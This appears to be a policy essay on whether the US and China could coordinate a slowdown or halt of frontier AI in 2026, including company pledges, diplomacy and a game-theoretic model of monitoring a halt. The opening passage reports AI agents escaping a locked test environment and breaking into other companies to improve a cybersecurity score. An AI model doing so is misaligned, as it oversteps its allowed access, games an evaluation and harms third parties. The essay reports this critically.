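Task length is a poor measure of danger because it shows only how much a model can do. Danger also depends on what the model will try to do, which computers it can reach and how well they are defended. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, and they didn't need a thousandfold improvement to do this. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could have caused a catastrophe.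 A model that could work for years but had no such inclinations might be quite safe.

Negotiators therefore need to know when particular dangerous systems will arrive, but the forecasts are decades apart. Amodei fears that a swarm could be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, which would be between March and September 2027. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had already built an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is 15 months away, or about four doublings at METR's rate.

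The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, got much later dates for a broader milestone. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median "superforecaster" 2047, assuming this happens this century, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Even if a treaty first drafted in 2026 took 21 years to reach signature, as the one on chemical weapons did, it would be ready to sign in 2047.

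The panel answered in April and May, before the incidents of the summer. OpenAI may miss its own target of March 2028, but that date is more relevant to a halt than 2047, because an AI that could do AI research might produce a dangerous successor long before any AI could replace every lawyer and accountant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty aims to stop development before AI research is automated, so on OpenAI's timetable the treaty's supporters have little more than a year.

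### The petition and the company leaders

In 2026 people inside the companies began publicly asking for a slower pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the change to a series of disclosures. In April Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June Anthropic called for a way to pause AI worldwide. OpenAI's break-in followed in July, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The breach led OpenAI to pause its own training for a time.

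The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared later that month. A GitHub user copied the list of signatories on 28 July, when 1,134 people had signed (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*). Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI signed, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

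The signatories asked for tools that would give the world "the option to buy time", but did not ask anyone to slow down. This made it easy for people who disagreed about using that option to sign the same petition. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, saying he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

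In early September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the petition, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing. Days later, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other laboratories, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

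Anthropic promised to carry out only the first step of Amodei's plan regardless of what other companies did, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Shared limits on the pace of progress depended on other companies and on government support, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver. He asked governments to coordinate with authoritarian states only "to the extent this is possible".

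Anthropic's only unconditional promise was to let outsiders watch. Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace", but his plan sets no rate or date. He also expected that under coordinated pacing the companies would keep their commercial advantage and the United States would keep its lead.

Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. In a post on 13 September he argued that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also supported federal regulation and asked for Washington's help with international coordination, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. Like Amodei, he said pacing did not mean stopping. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but the Chinese account gives no figure for the slowdown. Elon Musk, whose company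 SpaceX also develops AI, also called for a slower pace.

News reports sometimes made these statements sound stronger than they were. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes Amodei as announcing "a precautionary slowdown" and Altman as scaling back his company's development. Neither man publicly promised to stop if named rivals stopped too. Such a conditional pledge would have given the other companies, and perhaps China, something to accept or refuse.

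Anthropic went further in November, 11 weeks after the September essay, when it announced its training delay and its 14-day wait. Outside evaluators had already started work there. Amodei said the company postponed training mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). On the same day, Altman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

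In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Six days later he wrote that a global pause that included China was worth trying for, though unlikely. He may see no conflict between these positions, since including China would address his worry about authoritarian states getting ahead. But a government trying to learn what the industry wanted could have got two different answers within a week.

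### From two rejections to a dialogue

Both governments reacted badly to the September statements. On 14 September President Trump posted that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was speaking on stage, and told the audience that nothing Amodei had said would "stop our progress". Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, takes these responses to mean that both countries rejected a slowdown.

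The rejected idea came from American companies. Neither government is known to have proposed a slowdown to the other in 2026.

The two governments were already talking about AI. Their negotiators discussed it at trade talks the following weekend, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, used the meetings to work on a channel for reporting incidents. President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the end of the visit, the two countries announced the incident channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November.

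Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls the dialogue's subject "artificial intelligence". The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the administration's name for all AI. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, and its title doesn't show that the governments plan to limit superintelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that neither side had explained which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each would tell the other.

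Chinese negotiators ran short of time in September and left the details for November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television. The commentary names three subjects for the next round. The two sides would try to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. China also wanted to bring more countries into the discussion.

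These are sensible things to settle before negotiating a limit, because rivals can't agree to stop at a danger they define differently, but they are very early steps. Including more countries might make an eventual agreement fairer but would probably delay it. The commentary quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney, who thought his state could build trust with China first while the federal government moved more slowly.

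On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says it encourages industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of evaluators. Deadlines followed on 3 December, when the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

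If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors about three months after signing. That is fast, and the auditors would be useful in any later agreement because companies that already admit them would have less to set up. But the deadlines concern who checks the companies and don't limit how capable a model may become or how quickly.

### Did the November talks take place?

The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

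In Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would restrict how armies use AI but not how fast either country builds models.

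The US and Chinese leaders may have agreed on something more. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Xi's words, as Xinhua reported them, were less specific, and Bessent's description was narrower. Until one of the governments publishes the guardrails, it is safer not to count them.

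The leaders talked about AI in November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue itself held its planned session. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. The governments may regard the Shenzhen meeting as the November round, officials may have met without announcing it, or the session may have been delayed.

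Gilad Abiri, the legal scholar who wrote the 财新网 commentary, thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent is also interested in testing before release, so this might be the easiest first obligation to agree on. It would still miss much of the danger, because a company can use a model inside its own laboratory to build the next one without ever releasing it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test.

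### Why both governments refused to slow down

Trump's stated reason is that the United States must win. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September. He insisted he wasn't downplaying the risk, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that at the Washington summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership. Amodei shares some of this worry, and warned in September that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

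The strength of this reason depends on how far ahead the United States is. In mtslive's *America First*, a commentator argues that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could set the pace by itself. People who say that China is far behind can't easily also say that any American slowdown would hand China the lead, since a short halt would leave the United States in front. A long halt could still let China overtake it.

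Beijing suspects that a slowdown is meant to keep China in second place. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts that the United States has restricted China's access to chips since October 2022 to slow its progress in AI. Amodei proposes that China coordinate while Washington keeps the restrictions. A professor at the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that Amodei's essay was "self-serving editorializing" by a company that saw its lead vanishing. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said that Xi saw AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power and would not ask for American permission to speed up or slow down.

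Chen's description explains why China might refuse even a fair offer. Suspicion about motives is a weaker reason to refuse, because a proposal can serve its proposer and still be good for everyone else. China would give up its chance of overtaking its rival, but it would also escape a race in which the rival has about seven times as much compute. If AI speeds up AI research, a gap of a few months could become much wider.

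China fears that a pause in training frontier models would freeze the American lead, while many Americans fear that it would give China time to catch up. Which of them is right depends largely on chips. If both countries stopped training but China went on improving its chip factories, the American lead would shrink during the pause. If the agreement also froze chipmaking, or if export controls kept working, the lead would last. An agreement would have to settle this issue openly, and in November the two governments were moving apart on it. The United States tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists them among the strains on the truce. The meeting left the chip disputes unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

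Washington had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a reporter asked about it on 16 November, China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive blocs in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). If the Chinese government sees itself as the target of such a bloc, it has less reason to believe that the bloc's members want a slowdown for safety's sake.

Investors also have a lot to lose. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market depends on the story people tell about AI, and that a record third of American wealth depends on those shares. On the Monday after the September statements, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, fell 13% in Tokyo, and Samsung and SK Hynix each fell more than 4% in Seoul. One day's prices prove little, but these falls followed statements that promised almost nothing. A president who announced a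 real halt could expect a much larger fall, and would have to explain it to voters whose pensions are invested in shares.

The companies calling for restraint depend on the same investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion ahead of its share sale. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and so doesn't want the companies to regulate themselves. Altman confirmed in September that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, so that it could put safety first. The delay temporarily removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI's existing investors still expect a return.

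Finally, the governments may not believe the warnings. In September a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10%. Guo called such talk fear-mongering. ABC News found that analysts disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, though they agreed one would hurt both countries. Officials who want to dismiss the danger can also point out that Amodei, the best-known advocate of pacing, thinks companies can build AI safely and keeps building it.

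Better evidence might persuade people who refuse an agreement because they doubt that AI is dangerous, but it might not persuade those who refuse because they want to win. Evidence that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous is also evidence that it is worth having.

### Is there still time?

On a pessimistic reading, governments have already shown in 2026 that they can't act fast enough. More than four months passed between the petition and early December, long enough at METR's rate for the tasks that AI could complete to more than double in length. The United States and China set up a dialogue and an emergency channel, and agreed on a principle about military decisions. They had not publicly agreed on what counted as a serious incident, let alone on any limit. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told Forlini in September that an agreement was "a long way" off because the two countries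 hadn't settled basic matters such as which models to test. The only measures that did slow development, such as Anthropic's delay, came from companies acting alone.

On the optimistic reading, people changed their positions within months, usually after something had gone wrong. In 2023 Amodei thought pausing made little sense, but by September 2026 he was asking for limits on the pace of progress. Altman had previously been a leading advocate of acceleration. The Trump administration, which had favoured leaving the companies alone, began supervising the release of powerful models after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. The two governments made dismissive remarks on 14 September and announced their dialogue twelve days later. Kreps, who studies the politics of technology, told ABC News that rivalry made aggressive joint action very difficult, but other analysts thought modest steps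 could lead to closer cooperation.

The optimists are right that the United States and China can agree quickly when both want to. Bessent was working on the incident channel the weekend before Xi arrived, and the two countries announced it within a week. But so far they have agreed only on measures that require them to give up almost nothing. The channel is a telephone line that leaves each country free to build whatever it likes, so the speed of that agreement is weak evidence about how fast they could agree on a halt.

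It is also unclear how much the incidents themselves achieved. Altman's September statements came more than seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but only days after Coxon's resignation. Public alarm, pressure from employees and the approaching summit may all have influenced him. A worse incident might persuade governments to stop, or it might convince each of them that it needed stronger AI to defend itself, much as Sputnik led the United States to spend far more on rockets.

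Goertzel and Pitt seem to have been right that governments wait for a shock, but they may have been too quick to assume that agreement must then be slow. The treaty limiting nuclear tests was signed less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, largely because negotiators had already spent years arguing over the details. No officials have done the equivalent work for AI, though researchers have written drafts. Preparing a halt in advance would shorten any talks that followed a shock.

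Verification would also take time. The monitoring equipment in Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. If the United States and China insisted on having it first and began today, they might finish just before OpenAI's target date or well after it. If they waited a year to begin, they would almost certainly miss that date and have to rely on human inspectors, or on what satellites and spies could see.

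They could also stop without a treaty. In 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain jointly halted nuclear testing about seven months after the first Soviet pledge to stop. Two governments that wanted to stop frontier AI development could likewise do so before March 2028, but as in 1958, there would be no inspectors.

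## How long would an agreement hold once it was signed?

The nuclear testing halt of 1958 ended when the Soviet Union broke it. A joint halt to frontier AI would become easier to break over time, even if both countries complied, because both would continue to install chips. A government that began a secret programme two years into the halt would have much more computing power than one that began in the first week. It would therefore need less time to reach the frozen frontier, leaving its rival less time to respond.

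Gan's main example in *Agreements Have a Clock* is a 36-month halt. After about 19 months, the monitoring that would prevent cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind when the halt begins and would need 12 months to catch up. If the leader can restart its own work at once, it has those 12 months to respond.

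Some of the follower's progress would come from diffusion and the rest from its own research, but only the research depends on how many chips it has. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is enough to double research capacity every year. A secret programme that began at month 24 would have four times the research capacity of one that began on the first day, and would catch up in 5.74 months.

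Meanwhile, the gap between the two countries' best models would be the same as when the halt began, so a government that judged its safety by that gap would miss the change. A fixed deadline for inspectors to find secret programmes would also fail. Ten months would be soon enough at the start of the halt, but a programme that began at month 12 would overtake the leader after 8.61 months.

### How much monitoring is enough

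Gan models a single review of the agreement. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and if the follower refuses, both countries race. If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring and then either complies or secretly advances. The level of monitoring, m, is the average number of times a month that inspectors would find proof of a secret programme if one existed.

If inspectors find the programme within the response window, w, the other country restarts and both race, which is worth R = 1.0 to each. If they don't, the cheater advances alone and gets T = 3.2. Complying is worth C = 2.5. These are the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from Gan's example.

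A cheater escapes detection with probability e^(−mw), so cheating is worth 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) on average. It stops being worthwhile once the chance of escape falls to 1.5/2.2, or 68%. Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

m ≥ x/w, where x = ln((T − R)/(C − R)) = 0.383.

Here x measures the temptation to break out. The shorter the window, the more frequent the findings must be.

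Monitoring must also be cheap enough that both countries prefer the agreement to a race. Before monitoring costs, the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing. Gan sets the unit cost, k, at 27, so the most that either country would pay for is

m ≤ (C − R)/k = 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month.

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

| Month of the halt | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after paying for them |
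|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worth its cost at month 18.9, when its value to each country falls below the 1.0 that country would get from racing. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would refuse to pay for inspections.

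Monitoring at the start is surprisingly light. At a detection rate of 0.0319 per month, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme and would have only a 32% chance of finding it within the 12-month window. That chance is enough to deter a breakout because success would raise a country's payoff by only 0.7, while failure would lower it by 1.5.

A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, inspectors would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Light monitoring is therefore safe only if each government has correctly judged how tempted the other is to cheat. If the follower's government secretly cares more about winning than the leading country supposes, inspectors will probably miss its cheating.

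### What moves the date

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different dates:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The leader takes one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
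| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, and no diffusion | Never begins |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the halt. After month 31.8, a secret programme couldn't catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

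A two-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement by eight months, because the leader can no longer wait until the window shrinks to 6.89 months. Governments could avoid some of this loss by keeping research teams and data centres ready to restart, although a rival might mistake those preparations for a breakout.

Matched safety research helps by making the agreement more valuable. Both countries would promise to do the same amount, and inspectors would check that they did. In Gan's simulation this cuts the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month halt by about a third. He applies the same cut to the game, where the chance of catastrophe under cooperation falls from 10% to 6.8% and C rises to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and both countries will pay more to prevent it, so a window of 5.44 months is long enough. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost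 of monitoring by more than 27%.

Agreements are hardest for rivals with similar amounts of compute, because a follower that relies on its own research instead of diffusion catches up faster from the same six-month lag. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would let such rivals start an agreement, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

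When countries have equal models, one that secretly advances takes the lead immediately, so deterrence is possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. The agreement lasts until month 12.4 if a country needs the equivalent of 12 months' full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, but it never begins if six months' progress is enough.

### When a race looks fatal

An agreement also fails if a country wouldn't carry out its threat to restart. In the main example, restarting wins back control worth 1.2 and adds 0.8 in spending and danger, so the threat is believable. But those figures are based on a 40% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. At the 80% chance in Gan's takeoff scenario, the control the leader could win back is worth only 0.4, less than the extra spending alone, so the leader would rather wait.

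Safety research during the halt gradually makes a race less deadly, so after 6.1 months the threat to race becomes believable. By month 10.4, monitoring has become too expensive. The agreement therefore works only for the roughly four months in between.

Less danger doesn't necessarily make the agreement last longer. Gan also tries a scenario in which a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe. The threat to restart is believable immediately, but avoiding a race is worth so little that cooperation ends at month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 5.3.

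In Gan's model, countries can respond to cheating only by restarting their own programmes or waiting. Sanctions or sabotage, which MIRI's draft treaty allows, could punish a cheater without adding a second dangerous programme. When governments are very frightened of a race, a threat to use these measures would be easier to believe than a threat to restart, though sabotage could start a war.

### What the game leaves out

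These dates rest on illustrative values for the cost of monitoring and the payoffs, so they are not forecasts. The finding that a secret programme gets faster as compute grows is more reliable.

The game also covers only one review at a time. Real governments would meet again, and the prospect of years of further cooperation might make them less willing to cheat. However, real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms, which never happens in the game. Even with enough monitoring, both countries might race because each expects the other to.

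A more serious problem is that Gan treats being overtaken during the halt as a decisive loss. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months. The follower passes the frozen frontier, but it then has nobody to copy and its own research is slow. After restarting, the leader still finishes first, at month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it, perhaps to disable the leader's computers. If all that counts is who finishes first, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating, and the leader has much less reason to fear the follower's shrinking catch-up time.

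The value of a longer halt is also uncertain. If the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes, extending a joint halt from 24 months to 36 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 7% to 2.3%, and a 48-month halt lowers it to 1.5%. The first two years bring most of the benefit, and cooperation in the main example lasts for most of that time. But if the danger continues until both countries finish, a 24-month halt leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

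### A five-year pause

Plan A's pause would last from 2035 to 2040, and Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, write that it could continue indefinitely if nobody had learned to make superintelligence safe. On Gan's assumptions about compute, even five years would be very hard to sustain. His equations, carried forward, imply that a secret programme would need about two months to catch up at month 48, and little more than one near the end of the pause. For both countries to keep paying for monitoring, its cost would have to fall by about 70% by month 48, and by more than 80% before the pause ended.

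*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, predicts that the deal will become more stable as AI gets better at enforcing it and lie detectors make cheating harder to hide. The review puts the chance of reliable lie detection arriving in time at about 70%.

Plan A would also slow the growth of compute. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, compute in the scenario grows about fivefold a year until 2033, but only 26% to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040. Gan assumes fourfold growth. With the slower rates and the same 12-month window at the start, an agreement would last about three years under his equations if compute grew 100% a year, and nearly eight if it grew 26%.

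Those figures may be too generous for Plan A. Gan's halt begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems, while Plan A pauses much later, when AI is as capable as the best human experts. In Gan's model, research at that level goes ten times as fast for the same compute, so the response window could start well below 12 months.

The deal could also collapse openly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan, cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, the chance over five years would be 29%. The contributor thinks a secret project is less likely to ruin the deal, at around 20%. Better monitoring would do little to stop a new president who wanted to leave the deal.

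In his Forethought essay, Tom Davidson worries that the growing stock of chips would be like dry tinder if the deal failed. Compute in Plan A grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a takeoff about five times faster. A takeoff that would have lasted a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

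A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that extra chips can't speed up some steps, such as an experiment that takes a week to give a result. That makes a one-day takeoff hard to believe, but a month-long takeoff would still leave a rival very little time. *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that speed may not be the main danger, since years of safety research might matter more. Gan's simulations offer some support for this, because longer joint halts end with less risk even though compute grows throughout them, at least if safety research works as well as he assumes.

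Under Plan A, each country could respond to a breakout by destroying the other's data centres. Davidson doubts that a government would do so. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between both countries losing their data centres and neither losing them. By 2040, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but after the destruction each country would have only the chips it had stored under the deal, leaving China with a tenth as much as the United States. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild.

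His possible remedy is to program AI systems to attack after a violation without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay about the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before either side uses this weapon. Inspectors will sometimes be wrong, so a lasting agreement would need smaller penalties and a way to resolve doubtful cases.

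### Would a limit on chips stop the clock?

In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because research capacity grows. If both countries stopped adding chips, and nothing else made secret research more productive, the window would stay the same length while the halt lasted. A loose limit would achieve much less. For example, Plan A would cap growth in the production of chips and robots at fourfold a year in the early 2030s, which is as fast as compute grows in Gan's example.

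Better training methods could weaken an agreement over time even without new chips. For a secret programme that could use them, the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites would roughly equal doubling its compute every 7.6 months, not much slower than Gan's six months. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes letting an international agency lower the limit on training to compensate for better methods. A lower limit would restrain declared laboratories, but it would help against secret ones only if inspectors could find smaller clusters.

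A freeze on chips might also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need chips to test ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so slower growth in compute slows algorithmic progress too. But the model excludes by assumption the scenario many supporters of a halt fear most, a takeoff in which AI keeps improving its own software without more compute.

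Fewer chips would also make inspection easier. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. If total compute grew a hundredfold and a country could still hide that share, its secret project would have half as much compute as the whole world had at the start. To hold the project to its original size, inspectors would have to account for 99.995% of all chips instead of 99.5%. Ordinary computers could become a problem too, so Plan A would consider capping or redesigning consumer chips if their production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

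Plan A lets compute grow because its contributors want AI to improve during the slowdown and think chips are easier to guard than ideas. Extra chips would also let developers choose safer but computationally less efficient methods, such as having models reason in readable text rather than in numbers people can't interpret. Freezing compute would lengthen the response window but lose some of that safety.

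Davidson leans towards freezing chips first and letting software improve slowly. If that proved too dangerous, countries could add chips later, whereas governments that had built huge data centres would be very reluctant to destroy them. He is right that chips would be hard to give up, but better software is also hard to take back. A government can at least dismantle a data centre, but it can't retrieve an algorithm that has leaked to a secret project.

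## What can be done between stopping alone and a worldwide agreement?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* sorts strategies for reducing the danger from AI by how many people would have to cooperate. Some need everyone, so a single defector can ruin them; some need a majority of a large group, such as a legislature; and some need only a few people with enough talent and money. Yudkowsky thought the first kind was unworkable and the second could work if supporters had decades to build a movement. At the time he put most of his hope in a small team building a safe AI first. He now wants the major powers to ban superintelligence, which needs far more people to agree.

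The number of parties a halt needs depends mostly on how long it has to last, because it must include everyone who could reach the frontier before it ends. A single laboratory can delay progress for almost no time, because its rivals are equally advanced. A halt by all the leading American companies might last six to 16 months before Chinese companies overtook them. MIRI estimates that the United States and China could sustain a halt for a couple of years on their own. A ten-year halt would need nearly every country with a chip supply, and more countries would have to join as training became cheaper.

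### Promising to stop if others do

A country can make a conditional pledge to stop if named others stop too. This removes most of the disadvantage of going first, because the country keeps working until the others act. In the assurance game that Gan's formulas produce, a country that stops and hopes its rival will follow may end up with a payoff of 0.3, while one that makes a conditional pledge gets at least 0.4, unless its rival only pretends to stop. The pledge is much less useful in a prisoner's dilemma, because the rival knows that the country would gain by breaking its word once the rival had stopped.

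Kennedy's 1963 pledge not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless other countries did was easy to verify, because everyone knew what counted as a test and foreign governments could detect one.

The heads of AI companies have been much vaguer. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

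At another Davos session, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis suggested that a "slightly slower pace" might be good, though it "would require some coordination". Amodei, who expected AGI sooner than Hassabis, said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator told Amodei he could just slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it would be very hard to reach an enforceable agreement with them. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the only competition left would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

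Neither man promised anything. Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question about what he would advocate, and Google could carry on even if he advocated a pause. The condition in the question was also close to impossible to meet. It required every company to pause, though a handful of laboratories could do so without the rest, and any company could release the others by refusing. Amodei's condition was a policy that only governments could adopt, and he didn't say what he and Hassabis would do if governments adopted it. Anthropic came closer to a promise in June, when it said it expected to join a pause if others at the frontier verifiably paused, but it didn't name the others.

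An older promise shows how little a vague condition can bind the company that sets it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI undertook to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter suggested that "close" might mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years. At Davos, Amodei said he thought AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, perhaps a little longer. OpenAI kept competing with Anthropic. It could say that it didn't believe the forecast or that Anthropic wasn't careful enough, and nobody outside OpenAI had the standing to challenge either claim.

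Treaties often contain conditions like these, and the wording can decide whether they ever take effect. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered, so no small country could block it. It took effect on schedule in January 1989. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by all 44 listed countries, and after three decades it still isn't in force. A usable AI pledge would probably follow the Montreal model. It would name the companies that count and how many of them must join, and it would specify which training stops, what evidence is enough and when work can resume.

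Even a precise pledge reveals little about whoever makes it, because a promise that requires nothing until rivals act is easy to make for someone who expects them never to act. A company could make its promise more convincing by carrying out part of it early, for instance by admitting inspectors before its rivals agree to anything. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a step in that direction.

Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei wants an American antitrust waiver, but Constantin points out that the companies have nobody in Europe to ask for one. Altman suggested on 12 September that a coordinated plan might be coming soon (Oreskovic 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). The White House accord that followed has produced deadlines for auditors and safety teams, but no promise by any company to stop if another does.

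### A few leaders first

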